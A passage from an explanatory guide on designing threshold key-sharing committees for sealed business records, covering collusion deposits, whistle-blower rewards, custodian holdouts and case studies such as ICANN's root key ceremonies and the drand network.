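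These figures are too low for sealed records because Lin and colleagues assume that every leak becomes public and that the leakers then lose their place on the committee. They mainly study committees that hide blockchain transactions briefly, until their order is fixed. But a competitor who has bought the manufacturer's price limit will keep quiet about it. Colluders whom nobody identifies can sell again next month, so the penalty would have to cover everything they could ever sell, however often the committee changes its keys.

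The formula also covers only current and later records, because earlier transactions are already public. A leaked archive key opens old records too, and Lin and colleagues say their figure is only a lower bound for data that is never released. If a committee has sealed 200 of these records and will seal 200 more under the same key, three colluders could earn €120 million, so each deposit would have to be €40 million.

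### Reducing what one leak opens

Few custodians could put up €20 million. If a trustee could otherwise earn 5% on the money, even a €100,000 deposit costs them €5,000 a year, more than the €2,000 fee in the earlier example. Reducing the gain from collusion is usually cheaper than raising the penalty.

Giving each record its own key is not enough, because the committee's key unlocks all the record keys and colluders can sell their shares of it. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in Shutter, a network that hides blockchain transactions. Its members derive a new key for every short period from one long-lived key, so any group that can sell one period's key can sell the long-lived key instead.

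Replacing the committee's key at intervals solves this problem for transactions that soon become public, but only part of it for sealed records, because the custodians still need their old shares for old disputes. If the same five custodians hold shares of twenty keys, three of them can sell all twenty. The parties therefore also have to use different custodians for different keys.

Suppose they recruit a pool of 30 custodians and divide the 200 records into 20 batches of ten. For each batch, they draw five custodians at random to form a 3-of-5 committee with its own key. Any particular three custodians will serve together on only about one committee in 400. Larger groups can open more records, but they must split the proceeds among more people.

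| Colluders in the pool of 30 | Records they can open, on average | Average gain per colluder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | €49,000 |
| 10 | 38 | €1.1 million |
| 22 | 180 | €2.4 million |
| 30 | 200 | €2.0 million |

Lin and colleagues show that when all custodians post the same deposit, it has to match the highest gain per member that any colluding group can achieve, and that the smallest group does not always have the highest gain. Here the gain per member peaks at 22 colluders, so a deposit of about €2.4 million is enough on average, an eighth of what a single committee would need. Keeping 22 institutions quiet would also be much harder than keeping three. But few parties could find 30 suitable custodians, and the draw would have to respect the limits on states and shared suppliers. The parties should also check the actual draw, since an unlucky one may put the same three custodians on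 several committees.

A smaller committee can limit openings with hardware. If each custodian's device keeps the share inside it and can take part in at most two openings a month, colluders can sell no more than 24 records a year, even if they hand the devices to the buyer. The deposit then has to cover only what they could sell before someone notices. This limit depends on the device makers being trustworthy. It would also make a court that needs thirty records at once wait over a year, unless the rules allow an exception.

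### Paying the first colluder to talk

Since outsiders can't see collusion, several schemes reward a colluder for reporting it. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems*, every custodian leaves a deposit with an escrow service, which can be a program on a blockchain. Anyone who submits proof of collusion gets a reward, and all the other custodians lose their deposits. (The paper calls this "framing", but it means reporting real collusion.)

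Suppose each member of the 3-of-5 committee deposits €100,000, and the reward for reporting collusion is €200,000. Three colluders who sell a record for €300,000 get €100,000 each if they all stay silent. If one reports the others first, it gets €200,000 and the others lose their deposits. Each colluder is therefore better off reporting, whatever it expects the others to do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and custodians who foresee it should refuse to collude.

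Too large a reward for whistle-blowing can make collusion more profitable. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021) gives a whistle-blower the deposits of all the other escrow agents. If the 3-of-5 committee copied this, the reward would be €400,000, half of it from the two innocent custodians. Three colluders could sell the record, have one of them report the others, and share the innocent custodians' €200,000 on top of the proceeds of the sale. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* avoids this by limiting the reward to what the reporter's accomplices lose and destroying the rest of the forfeited deposits.

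The dilemma also weakens when one company controls several shares. Suppose a holding company owns two of the three colluding custodians. It earns €200,000 by staying silent. If it reports, it collects the €200,000 reward but loses its other custodian's deposit, which leaves €100,000, so it will stay silent. The inventory of owners therefore matters for deposits as well as for counting shares.

Under this scheme, innocent custodians lose their deposits because the proof shows that somebody colluded but not who. A university archive is unlikely to risk €100,000 on the honesty of four other institutions. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar race to report, without assuming anything about how the colluders communicate. For 3-of-5, the race deters collusion if at most one custodian acts out of malice instead of for profit.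 With two malicious custodians, it can penalise two innocent ones.

Gong and colleagues protect innocent custodians by changing the access rule. Seven custodians are numbered 1 to 7, and only these groups of three can open a record: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Any two custodians are together in exactly one group, so if 2 and 7 report a collusion, the third member must have been 5. The scheme rewards the two who report and penalises the third, so a custodian who expects to be the slowest to report will refuse to join the collusion.

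With this protection, three absent custodians can block every opening if they form one of the groups, whereas it takes five under an ordinary 3-of-7 rule. Using the earlier 5% and 10% chances, the risk of a wrongful opening is 0.087% and the risk of a lost one is 0.68%. A plain 4-of-7 rule reduces these to 0.019% and 0.27%. The deterrent in this small example also works only if none of the custodians is malicious, although innocent custodians keep their money even if two are. Most committees would do better with 4-of-7 and a different way to identify colluders.

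### What counts as proof

A reward for reporting also invites false reports. In many of these schemes, the proof of collusion is knowledge of the secret. But the manufacturer already knows what its own agent's record contains. It could give the contents to a friendly custodian, who would falsely report collusion and share the reward. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for people who leave a backup of a cryptocurrency key with a committee. Allowing only custodians to report doesn't solve it, since the owner needs just one custodian as an accomplice, and the paper leaves the problem to future work.

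The parties could instead accept only the committee's whole private key as proof. If the custodians generated the key jointly, the manufacturer doesn't know it and can't make a false report. But colluders who exchange partial decryptions never learn the key, so none of them could prove that the collusion happened. A useful proof must be available whenever custodians collude and impossible for anyone to produce otherwise.

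Secret sharing with snitching, proposed by Dziembowski and colleagues, meets both requirements for a single shared secret. Anyone who reconstructs the secret has to compute a very large number of hashes. One machine can do this quickly, but a multiparty computation can't, because hash functions lack the simple algebraic structure that would make it fast. At least one colluder therefore has to do the hashing on its own machine, and the data it hashed can prove that another custodian took part. Even a dishonest dealer, such as a manufacturer, working with all the other custodians can't produce such a proof against an innocent custodian.

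The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- Computing large numbers of hashes jointly must remain impractical.
- No group of t custodians may trust each other completely, since its members would have no reason to report one another.
- The report must arrive before a lawful opening, because the same data proves nothing once custodians may reconstruct the secret.

The second condition fails if one company owns three of the five custodians. The third means that colluders who read a record shortly before a court orders it opened will probably escape.

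The scheme also takes more computation than threshold decryption. Each time the honest participants share a secret, they have to jointly compute a number of hashes that grows with the square of the committee's size. Five custodians at a security level of 128 would need 3,200 hashes. This is too slow for an agent that seals thousands of records a day, but it might be acceptable for a few very valuable records or for a key that protects one batch.

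Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) remove the need for honest participants to compute hashes jointly. Their stronger version also works when the colluders can use a third party they all trust, such as a program on a blockchain. For ordinary threshold decryption, Kelkar and colleagues cite a related design in which at least one colluder obtains proof whenever t custodians wrongly decrypt something. This kind of design fits sealed records better because custodians can open one record without rebuilding the committee's key.

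In their work on traitor tracing, Boneh and colleagues assume that colluders sell a program that decrypts records, and that a whistle-blower gives a copy to an investigator. The investigator doesn't need to understand the program's code, because the tracing procedure feeds it specially prepared ciphertexts and uses its outputs to identify at least one of the custodians whose shares went into it. They also consider programs made by fewer than t custodians, which need partial decryptions from others to work. Some of these are traceable too, but for others the investigator can only confirm a group that is already under suspicion. Farràs and Guiot (2025) extend the tracing of sold shares to access rules other than t-of-n, so a committee can use a nested rule and still trace sold shares.

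Colluders can avoid tracing by selling a service instead of a program. The buyer sends them a ciphertext, and they return the contents anonymously. If they receive a suspicious ciphertext, they can remember it and stop answering. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove an impossibility result for tracing when the device being traced remembers earlier queries.

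Boneh and colleagues doubt that buyers of blockchain transactions would want such a service, because the colluders would see each transaction first and could exploit it themselves. This worry would deter buyers of sealed records much less. A trust company can do little with the price limit for machine parts except sell it, so the competitor needn't mind that the trust company reads it first. A buyer who wants only one record doesn't need a decryption program, so tracing is most useful against custodians who sell access to a whole archive.

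### When colluders bind one another

Rewards for reporting collusion deter it because each colluder fears that another will talk. Criminal organisations reduce this fear by threatening informers. Kelkar and colleagues show that custodians could use money to discourage reporting in a similar way. Before colluding, each custodian puts up a bond in a program on a blockchain, and the program destroys the bonds if anyone reports. They call this "smart collusion".

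There is a proof that no system of deposits and rewards can rule out collusion. A reward has to come from the custodians' deposits, so a reporter can gain at most the deposits of all the others. On a 3-of-5 committee with deposits of €150,000 each, that is four deposits, or €600,000. If every colluder would lose a €600,000 bond after any report, none of them gains by reporting. This works even if the reporter is anonymous, because the program holding the bonds can destroy them all without knowing who reported. It also works if the proof of collusion would identify every colluder, because the bonds deter anyone from submitting it.

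The parties can, however, make smart collusion expensive. Let V be what each colluder gains from the sale, and let each custodian deposit slightly more than V + γ, where the parties choose γ. If exactly one person reports, that person receives the deposits of t custodians. If several report, nobody receives anything. Kelkar and colleagues prove that this deters colluders whose bonds are at most (t − 1)γ each.

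Colluders need an agreement that both deters reporting and covers their losses if one of them reports anyway. After a report, each of the other t − 1 colluders has earned V from the sale and lost V + γ, a net loss of γ. To keep them all willing, the agreement would have to make the reporter repay more than (t − 1)γ in total, which a smaller bond can't enforce. With V at €100,000 and γ at €50,000, a reporter on the 3-of-5 committee would gain €300,000 after getting its own deposit back, so a €100,000 bond would not stop it from reporting.

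The advantage therefore grows with the number of custodians needed to open a record. The table assumes that colluders could sell a record for €300,000.

| Access rule | Gain per colluder (V) | Extra amount (γ) | Deposit per custodian | Colluders' bonds it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | €100,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 | €100,000 each |
| 3-of-5 | €100,000 | €500,000 | €600,000 | €1 million each |
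| 4-of-7 | €75,000 | €50,000 | €125,000 | €150,000 each |
| 1,000-of-1,000 | €300 | €1,000 | €1,300 | €999,000 each |

A small deposit defeats colluders' bonds hundreds of times larger on a committee of a thousand, but on a committee of five, each extra euro of deposit forces them to add only two euros to their bonds. A rich buyer could lend them the money, so a small committee can't rely on deposits alone.

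The bonds may be hard to arrange. An audit firm or trust company would have to explain to its accountants why it locked up €100,000 in an anonymous program. It couldn't ask a court to enforce a secret agreement to break the law, so the colluders would have to trust the program's code. They would also have to leave the bonds in place for as long as a report could still earn a reward. If the parties keep the reward open for ten years, a colluder who gets its bond back after two can then report without losing it.

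Bormet and colleagues also let colluders rely on a trusted program, but they analyze only one way of using it to retaliate, as Kelkar and colleagues note. The stronger version of snitching therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility result. It can ensure that proof exists, but not that anyone with a large bond at stake will use it.

All these deposits depend on an estimate of V, and Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that the value of decrypting an arbitrary text may have no limit. They suggest letting the owner, here the manufacturer, choose how much protection it wants and pay a premium for it. The custodians would raise their deposits to match, and after a proven collusion the manufacturer would be paid first. On the 3-of-5 committee, covering a €300,000 loss as well as the reward would raise each deposit from €150,000 to €170,000. The manufacturer gains nothing by exaggerating its loss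 and then conspiring with the custodians, because its payout would come from their deposits. However, compensation for the manufacturer's loss deters colluders only if the loss is at least as large as the buyer's gain.

### Custodians who post no deposit

A court or regulator will not put up €100,000 to join a committee. The other custodians' deposits can partly make up for this, because Lin and colleagues' condition applies to each group's total deposits. Every group that can open a record must have deposited enough between them to cover the gain from colluding.

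Suppose the committee of three trustees and two public bodies holds the key shares to a record worth €300,000. Under 3-of-5, one trustee can open it with the two public bodies, so each trustee has to deposit the full €300,000. If the rule requires two trustees and one public body, every group that can open the record includes at least two trustees, so €150,000 from each is enough. The earlier comparison of risks did not include this advantage of the nested rule. If three of the five custodians were public bodies, they could open records under 3-of-5 without any trustee, and the trustees' deposits would not deter them.

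Public bodies and their staff have other things to lose. Lin and colleagues count legal penalties, lost income and damage to reputation in the same total as deposits. As with deposits, each loss multiplied by the chance of discovery must exceed the gain from collusion.

When a clerk might sell a key share, criminal liability is the best substitute for a large fine. It punishes the person who took the bribe, and prison can deter someone who has too little money to pay. In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. But prosecutors have to prove who did it. Mangipudi's *Realizing Information Escrows and Efficient Key-Management Using Threshold Cryptography* notes that legal action over leaked data is expensive and slow, and that responsibility is hard to establish. Criminal law is also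 a weak deterrent when a government orders its own officials to open a record, since the same government usually decides whether to prosecute them.

Prosecutors can get colluders to race to report each other without requiring deposits. Many competition authorities waive the fine for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck makers €2.9 billion for a cartel that had lasted 14 years, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The parties to a committee can't promise anyone immunity from prosecution, but they can promise in their contract not to sue the first custodian that reports collusion and provides evidence. Even with such an offer, colluders may stay silent for years, as the truck makers did.

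Losing its licence can cost a trust company far more than losing a deposit. Suppose the company earns €500,000 a year from all its clients, and losing its licence would cost it ten years' earnings, or €5 million. If a leak has a 25% chance of being discovered, the expected loss is €1.25 million. That outweighs the company's €100,000 share of the price of one record, but not its €20 million share for an archive of 200. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is only €50,000, too little to protect even one record. Universities and most non-profits have no licence that a leak would put at risk, and in many countries a company may not need a licence to hold a key share.

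Reputation has the same limits. Dziembowski and colleagues suggest that it could replace money in their scheme, because anyone could check a published proof and see which custodian had cheated. Without such a proof, a custodian accused of collusion can deny it. Even with one, a custodian can lose its reputation only once, but the gain from a permanent key grows with every record. Lin and colleagues show that no fixed loss, whether of money or reputation, is enough to deter collusion if a leaked capability keeps working indefinitely and future income is worth nearly as much as present income. They recommend either limiting how long the capability works or charging a separate penalty for every period it exposes. A contract could similarly set damages for each record opened, if the parties can prove which records the colluders read.

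Fines work poorly against public bodies, because taxpayers bear the cost. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of its whole workforce. The fine would have been £5.6 million without the regulator's policy of limiting fines to protect public bodies' budgets. Penalties that remove the benefit of collusion are more promising. A law could bar a tax authority from using anything it learned from a wrongful opening, and the committee's contract could end the authority's role as a custodian. The official who ordered the search could also be dismissed, at no cost to the public.

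All of these penalties deter more when discovery is more likely. The parties can raise the chance of discovery by testing private custodians with false offers. If real buyers approach a custodian about once in ten years and the parties secretly send a false buyer every two years, five out of six offers are tests. If the custodian can't tell them apart, a penalty of €120,000 is enough to deter it from taking €100,000, even though real collusion still leaves no trace. The contract would have to permit the tests, and they would not catch custodians who find a buyer themselves. Private parties should not test court clerks or regulators this way, because offering an official a bribe can be a crime even if the offer is a test. Police or an anti-corruption agency would have to run those tests.

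## Making sure custodians answer when they should

A custodian can keep a record shut by not answering, even if nobody has hacked the custodian and no state has forbidden it to respond. An archivist may forget that the share exists. A trust company may wait for the others to do the work, and a trade association may be slow to help a supplier that competes with its members. A custodian that realises nobody can open the record without it may ask for money. These lapses depend on what custodians gain or lose by answering, which the parties can change, although in the earlier calculations they were assigned a fixed chance q.

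### Holding out for payment

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier $1 million, and the supplier can prove it only with the manufacturer's record. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one custodian demands extra payment for its help. The supplier would pay almost $1 million to avoid losing the claim, while helping costs the custodian very little because it takes only a few seconds of computation. If they split the difference, the custodian gets about $500,000.

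Under 3-of-5, if one custodian doesn't answer, the supplier could turn to the other four. *Slack and Budget Breaking in Threshold Team Production* (2026) models teams that must deliver a set number of shares on time, and defines *slack* as the number of available shares beyond the threshold. With no slack, one member can cause a delay alone. When all five custodians are available, the slack is two, so it takes a blocking group of three to cause a delay.

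Absences leave fewer spare custodians. If three of the five must agree and two are ill, each of the other three can hold out alone. The table assumes that each custodian is absent 10% of the time, and that one custodian decides to hold out before knowing who else will answer. That custodian succeeds only if exactly t − 1 of the other four answer.

| Access rule | Custodians who must hold out together if all five are available | Chance that one can succeed alone | Average gain from trying alone |
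|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 4 | 0.36% | $1,800 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 4.9% | $24,300 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 29% | $145,800 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 66% | $328,050 |

Raising the threshold from three to four therefore makes a lone attempt six times as profitable. If five custodians hold out separately and each asks for $250,000, their demands total $1.25 million, so the supplier drops the claim and nobody gets anything.

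The manufacturer may also pay custodians to stay silent, since it would lose $1 million if the record were opened. It needs to pay only one custodian under 5-of-5, but three under 3-of-5. These payments are harder to detect than a demand for money. A supplier who receives a demand has reason to complain, but a manufacturer who pays for silence won't report it, and the custodian can claim that its device broke.

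One defence is to keep custodians from knowing whether their response is needed. *A mechanism design overview of Sedna* (2026) analyses a system that sends blockchain transactions in pieces, where the people handling the pieces may profit from a delay. The number of pieces needed stays secret until someone has enough of them, so anyone who withholds a piece has to guess whether it is needed. A committee's threshold is usually public, but whoever collects the partial decryptions can keep the number received secret until the deadline. Under 3-of-5, a custodian that holds out then risks its fee and its place on the committee for a 5% chance of success.

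A list of custodians who failed to answer may leave out others who colluded with them. *Accountable Liveness* (2025), which studies how to identify the computers that halt a network, points out that an attacker needs only just enough of its computers to fail and can have the rest behave perfectly. If six members of a 4-of-7 committee agree to keep a record shut, four can block it by staying silent while the other two answer promptly.

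### Wanting the other shares without sending one's own

Custodians who want to read the record themselves have another reason to stay silent. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assume that everyone wants to learn a secret and would also prefer that as few others as possible learn it. They are all supposed to broadcast their shares at the same moment. In a 3-of-5 scheme, custodian 1's choice depends on how many of the other four broadcast theirs:

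- If nobody else does, nobody learns the secret either way.
- If one other does, a broadcast by custodian 1 lets the three silent custodians learn the secret, but not custodian 1.
- If two others do, custodian 1 learns the secret either way, but by staying silent it keeps the two senders from learning it.
- If three or four others do, everyone learns the secret either way.

Custodian 1 never does worse by staying silent and sometimes does better. The same is true for the others, so nobody sends a share. Adding rounds doesn't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send a share in that round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague prove that no procedure with a known maximum length can solve this problem, and that no procedure of any kind can solve it for a 2-of-2 scheme.

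With three or more people, randomness can remove the incentive to withhold a share. In a 3-of-3 version, the participants toss coins in each attempt, and all three send their shares only if all the coins land heads. Someone who is due to send a share can't tell whether the others are about to send theirs. If that person cheats at the wrong moment, the others notice and stop, and nobody ever learns the secret. If nobody cheats but the coins don't all land heads, they try again with fresh shares. This takes 40 steps on average with fair coins, but the more someone would gain from being the only one to know the secret, the less likely heads must be.

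Most of this problem disappears when an outside court receives the plaintext. The custodians send their partial decryptions only to the court, so a custodian that stays silent learns nothing from the others. The impossibility results no longer apply, because they depend on the temptation to stay silent while learning from the others. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, likewise note that removing the trusted combiner would bring back Halpern and Teague's problem.

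One part of the argument still applies, which is that a single share often makes no difference to the outcome. This matters if answering takes effort. In Desmedt and Slinko's model, every member benefits if the committee acts, but only those who take part have to make the effort. If every member's choice matters, then in a stable outcome either a group just large enough to act does so, or nobody does (which is stable only if no member can act alone).

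A committee can also be stable when its members answer only some of the time. Suppose each member of a 2-of-3 committee gains €1,000 from an opening and pays €320 to take part. If each answers 80% of the time, no member gains by answering more or less often, and 90% of openings succeed. The same is true if each answers 20% of the time, except that only 10% of openings succeed. A committee can therefore be unreliable mainly because its members expect each other to be unreliable.

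In this model, a custodian never answers a request if opening the record would benefit it less than answering costs. An independent trustee is in this position because it gains nothing when a record opens. If checking a request costs the trustee €600 in staff time, it needs a fee above €600 or a penalty for not answering. The fee should not depend on whether the other custodians answer, so that the trustee has no reason to wait for them.

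The two firms face Halpern and Teague's full problem again if they open their records to each other directly. Each wants to read the other's log and keep its own shut, so each prefers to wait for the other to go first. Both should send what they hold to the tribunal, which can then open both records or neither.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and trust in those signatures starts from one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in secure devices at two sites in the United States and asks volunteers from outside the organisation to help control it.

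IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate a device. (IANA is the part of ICANN that runs the root.) Each officer holds the physical key to a safe deposit box at the site, which contains a smart card. Seven other volunteers keep recovery shares, and any five of them can unlock a backup if the devices fail. The list of current holders in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* gives these numbers:

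| Group | Volunteers | Needed to act | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, Virginia | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Officers, California | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Recovery share holders | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The 21 volunteers come from 17 countries, and 12 more people are on standby. Only the United States has two recovery share holders, so no country has the three needed to block a recovery. The devices are less widely spread, so the US government could close or seize both sites.

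ICANN calls these meetings ceremonies. Davies (2020), who runs these operations, reported in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that in ten years ICANN had solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. Then in February 2020 a safe failed to open the day before a ceremony. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, while the staff worried that the volunteers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

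The next was due on April 23, when the pandemic had stopped most travel. The root needed new signatures by July, or computers that checked them would have begun rejecting genuine answers. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options:

- hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three volunteers present
- use the three Virginia officers based in the United States, on a date when all three could come
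- hold it in California with local staff and no volunteers in the room
- stop signing the root and ask operators worldwide to turn off their checks

ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four different ICANN staff members in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that only seven people were in the facility. The volunteers took part by video and could object. The ceremony went ahead on the planned date and produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again that year.

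This kept the internet's names working, but ICANN's staff held four credentials when three were enough. Protection against insiders at that ceremony therefore came mainly from the public broadcast, the auditor and the watching volunteers, rather than from the threshold. Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a mailing list in March that using the credentials without the volunteers present would shatter confidence in the model. Davies said the worldwide spread of roles was "your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat.

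Custodians of sealed records can avoid having to travel by sending partial decryptions from wherever they are. They still need an emergency plan. People who improvise one under pressure will probably give the shares to whoever is nearest, which may be the organisation the committee was meant to restrain.

### A committee that never stops answering

Members of the drand network have to jointly sign a message every few seconds. The signatures produce random numbers that anyone can check, for uses such as lotteries and blockchains. drand describes the group behind it, the League of Entropy, as 15 independent organisations. Its thresholds have been bare majorities, such as the 11-of-21 and 8-of-14 in League of Entropy's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*. In June 2026, drand's status page showed 100% uptime over the previous 90 days.

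A committee can lose its spare members without anyone outside noticing, as happened on drand's test network. According to *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* (Romailler, 2024), the network started with 12 nodes and a threshold of seven. Two nodes failed during key generation, one organisation missed a software upgrade, and a new employee at another overwrote a key by mistake. That left eight working nodes, one more than necessary. During the next upgrade, connection errors stopped the network for about 45 minutes.

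A user would have seen a working service almost until the end, so the parties to sealed records should track how many custodians can still answer, as well as whether the last opening succeeded. Romailler also mentions "ceremony fatigue" among members who had to be online together too often. The new version of the software lets them join a ceremony at any time within a one-week period.

The random numbers come from machines that sign automatically, so the uptime figures are weak evidence of how reliably people would answer when they have to decide whether a dispute is real. The figures do show that independent organisations can keep shares usable for years.

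### Fees and retainers

The root key volunteers receive no salary. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* provides for airfare, accommodation and a stipend. The role still attracts candidates, presumably because it carries prestige. Guarding the records of a machine-parts order will carry none, so most trustees will want to be paid.

A retainer pays a custodian to keep its share safe and stay reachable. *Security Council Members* reports that the blockchain network Arbitrum pays each member of its emergency committee $5,000 a month in its own token and expects them to join drills. The organisers say in *Discussion* that they avoid emphasising the figure because they don't want to attract people who only want the money. Holding shares to sealed records should take far less work than serving on an emergency committee. At €2,000 a year each, five custodians would cost €60,000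 over six years. The parties should pay this into a trust account at the start, because the manufacturer may be bankrupt when the supplier needs the record.

Custodians also need a fee for each request. *VITĀRIT*, by Hanzlik, Kate and colleagues, proposes a payment system for committees that produce random numbers. Paying every member would let some collect without doing any work, so the system pays only the first members to answer correctly, and only as many as the service needs. This works well for random numbers, but a custodian of sealed records could answer early enough to be paid by approving every request unread.

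It would be better to pay the same fee to every custodian that gives a reasoned answer by the deadline, whether the answer is yes or no. At €1,000 each, a request to five custodians costs €5,000, compared with €3,000 if only the first three get paid. The applicant can pay in advance and recover the money if it wins. In a €40,000 dispute, €5,000 is an eighth of the claim, so a small supplier may need a waiver or a loan from the trust account.

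No ordinary fee can match a $500,000 payment to hold out, so the contract should ban side payments for opening a record or keeping it shut, and set damages for any custodian that takes one. It should also excuse custodians whom a state has forbidden to respond.

### Deadlines and deputies

ENS, a naming service for blockchain addresses, tested its eight-member council on January 19, 2026, by asking members to sign empty transactions. *Security Council* (2026) reports that the four required signatures arrived within two hours, and all eight in under two days. These are best-case times because members had nothing to dispute. Collecting signatures can take days when signers have to study a simulation first, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD upgrade playbook for multisig and security council chains*. In an emergency, the root key volunteers must be able to reach a site within about 48 to 72 hours.

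Five working days seems a reasonable deadline for an ordinary dispute, with a shorter one for emergencies. A custodian's silence should count as a missed deadline, never as consent.

Each custodian needs at least one deputy who can act during holidays and illness. The deputy should be allowed to use the custodian's device together with a colleague, rather than hold a separate copy of the share, which a thief could steal. Deputies should come from the custodian's own organisation, because borrowing one from another custodian would put two shares under the same control.

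A standby custodian takes over when an organisation leaves the committee. It should pass its checks in advance but receive no share until it takes over. Doing the checks early can save months. Dan Kaminsky, who held one of the DNS root key's recovery shares, died in 2021, and his successor took over only in 2022.

### Rehearsals and replacement

The test requests that help a committee estimate q can double as drills for custodians and their deputies. For each drill, the organisers seal a harmless file under the committee's real key and request it through the normal channel. Asking custodians to confirm in writing that they still have their shares is easier, but it doesn't show that the shares work. IANA does both for its recovery shares. Its *Trusted Community Representative Roles* calls for evidence of safe custody every year and a trip to test or update the card every five years.

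Optimism, another blockchain network, replaced its first system for checking that the people who control its funds could still sign. Cuesta Cañada (2026) explains in *Liveness Module* that malicious signers could have answered the checks while blocking everything else. The new system challenges the whole group, and if too few members answer in time, control passes to a fallback owner. Honest members can therefore remove the malicious ones, along with themselves, by refusing to answer. This works only if the threshold is more than half the group, because otherwise the malicious members might answer the challenge by themselves.

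Sealed records can't use a single fallback owner, because that organisation could then open everything. The software could instead encrypt each record key to two separate committees, either of which can open the record. With two independent 3-of-5 committees and the probabilities used earlier, the risk that a record stays sealed when it should be opened drops from 0.86% to 0.007%, while the risk that it is opened wrongly doubles to 0.23%. The parties have to set this up before sealing the record.

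It also helps if custodians can't tell drills from real requests. They can't see inside a sealed record, so a dummy record can carry an ordinary-looking order number. The organisers should not forge a court order, which may be a crime, but an arbitration institution could agree to issue test requests that look real.

The contract should specify when missed drills lead to replacement. Suppose there are four drills a year and the parties replace any custodian that misses two. A custodian that is absent half the time has a 69% chance of being caught within the year, and one that is absent 10% of the time has a 5% chance of losing its place unfairly. An appeal can protect custodians that were just unlucky. Whoever decides should be independent of both firms, or the manufacturer could use a missed drill to remove a custodian it dislikes just before a dispute.

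Lost custodians must be replaced while at least t custodians still work. Nobody can give a new custodian a share of an existing decryption key without help from t of the old ones, whereas software on a blockchain can name a new owner by itself. A 3-of-5 committee that has lost two shares should replace them immediately, since one more loss would leave too few shares to open any of the archive.

### Quick answers and careful ones

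Pressure to answer on time can lead custodians to approve everything, like the election trustees who pressed whatever buttons they were told to. Suppose three members of a 3-of-5 committee answer within an hour and fail to catch half of all forged requests, while the other two take several days and miss 5%. If they judge independently, a forgery succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 0.116% if all five are careful. The two careful members can't prevent this, because the record may be open before they finish reading the request.

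Separating the decision from the decryption gives them time to object. A timetable for a supplier that needs an answer within a week might look like this:

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each custodian confirms that it has the request and can use its share |
| 3 | Custodians send any objections, with reasons, to everyone |
| 4 | An arbitrator rules on the objections |
| 5 | Custodians send their partial decryptions to the tribunal |

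Everyone sees the objections at once but not how many custodians intend to help, so a custodian looking for a bribe still can't tell whether its share is decisive. A custodian that objects in good faith keeps its fee, but it pays damages if it keeps refusing after the arbitrator has rejected its reasons. The timetable relies on the contract, since any three custodians could still decrypt the record on the first day. The parties can make early decryption harder by using devices that enforce the delay.

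Some drills should contain a mistake, such as an order number that doesn't match the label or an expired court order. Otherwise, a custodian could pass every drill by approving requests without reading them. Custodians who approve a flawed request fail the drill, even if they answered within minutes.

Waiting is usually safer when custodians are still unsure at the deadline. Optimism (2024) calls this "safety over liveness" and accepts a temporary halt to avoid errors that could lose people's money. If the supplier might go out of business during the investigation, the tribunal can order the manufacturer to pay the disputed sum into a neutral account until it ends.

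## A complete worked choice, and how to review a committee that already exists

The manufacturer and the supplier can now choose a committee for the manufacturer's purchasing records. Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a custodian misbehaves | 5% a year |
| Chance that a custodian is absent | 10% per request |
| Records in the manufacturer's archive | 200, covering six years |
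| Price a buyer would pay for one record | €10,000 |
| Manufacturer's loss if someone wrongly opens the archive | €2 million |
| Disputes that need a record | Two a year, worth €40,000 each |
| A custodian's pay | €2,000 a year, plus €1,000 per request |
| Chance that a common cause nobody has found lets someone copy three shares | 1% a year |

### From nine candidates to seven

Nine organisations are willing to serve, and none of them has a stake in the firms' disputes. Four of them use the same technical support company, whose staff could copy their key shares.

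| Candidate | States that can reach it | Uses the support firm |
|---|---|---|
| University archive | EU | No |
| Records-storage company | EU | No |
| Trust company | EU | Yes |
| Audit firm | EU | Yes |
| Escrow company | UK, EU | Yes |
| Arbitration institution | UK | No |
| Trade association | UK | No |
| Fiduciary company | Switzerland | Yes |
| Non-profit | Switzerland | No |

The table again counts the EU as one state. The EU can reach five candidates, enough to open every record even under a 5-of-9 rule. A 4-of-7 committee can have at most three custodians within reach of any one state or company.

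The firms remove the audit firm, which also audits the manufacturer, and the escrow company, whose key staff live in Germany. That leaves seven custodians: three within reach of the EU, two in the UK and two in Switzerland. The support firm now serves two of the seven.

### When the two firms hold shares

The firms could save money by holding two of the five shares themselves and hiring only three neutral custodians. The usual 3-of-5 calculation gives a 0.116% risk of wrongful opening and a 0.86% risk that the records can't be opened when needed, but both figures are wrong for this committee because the calculation treats the two firms like any other custodians.

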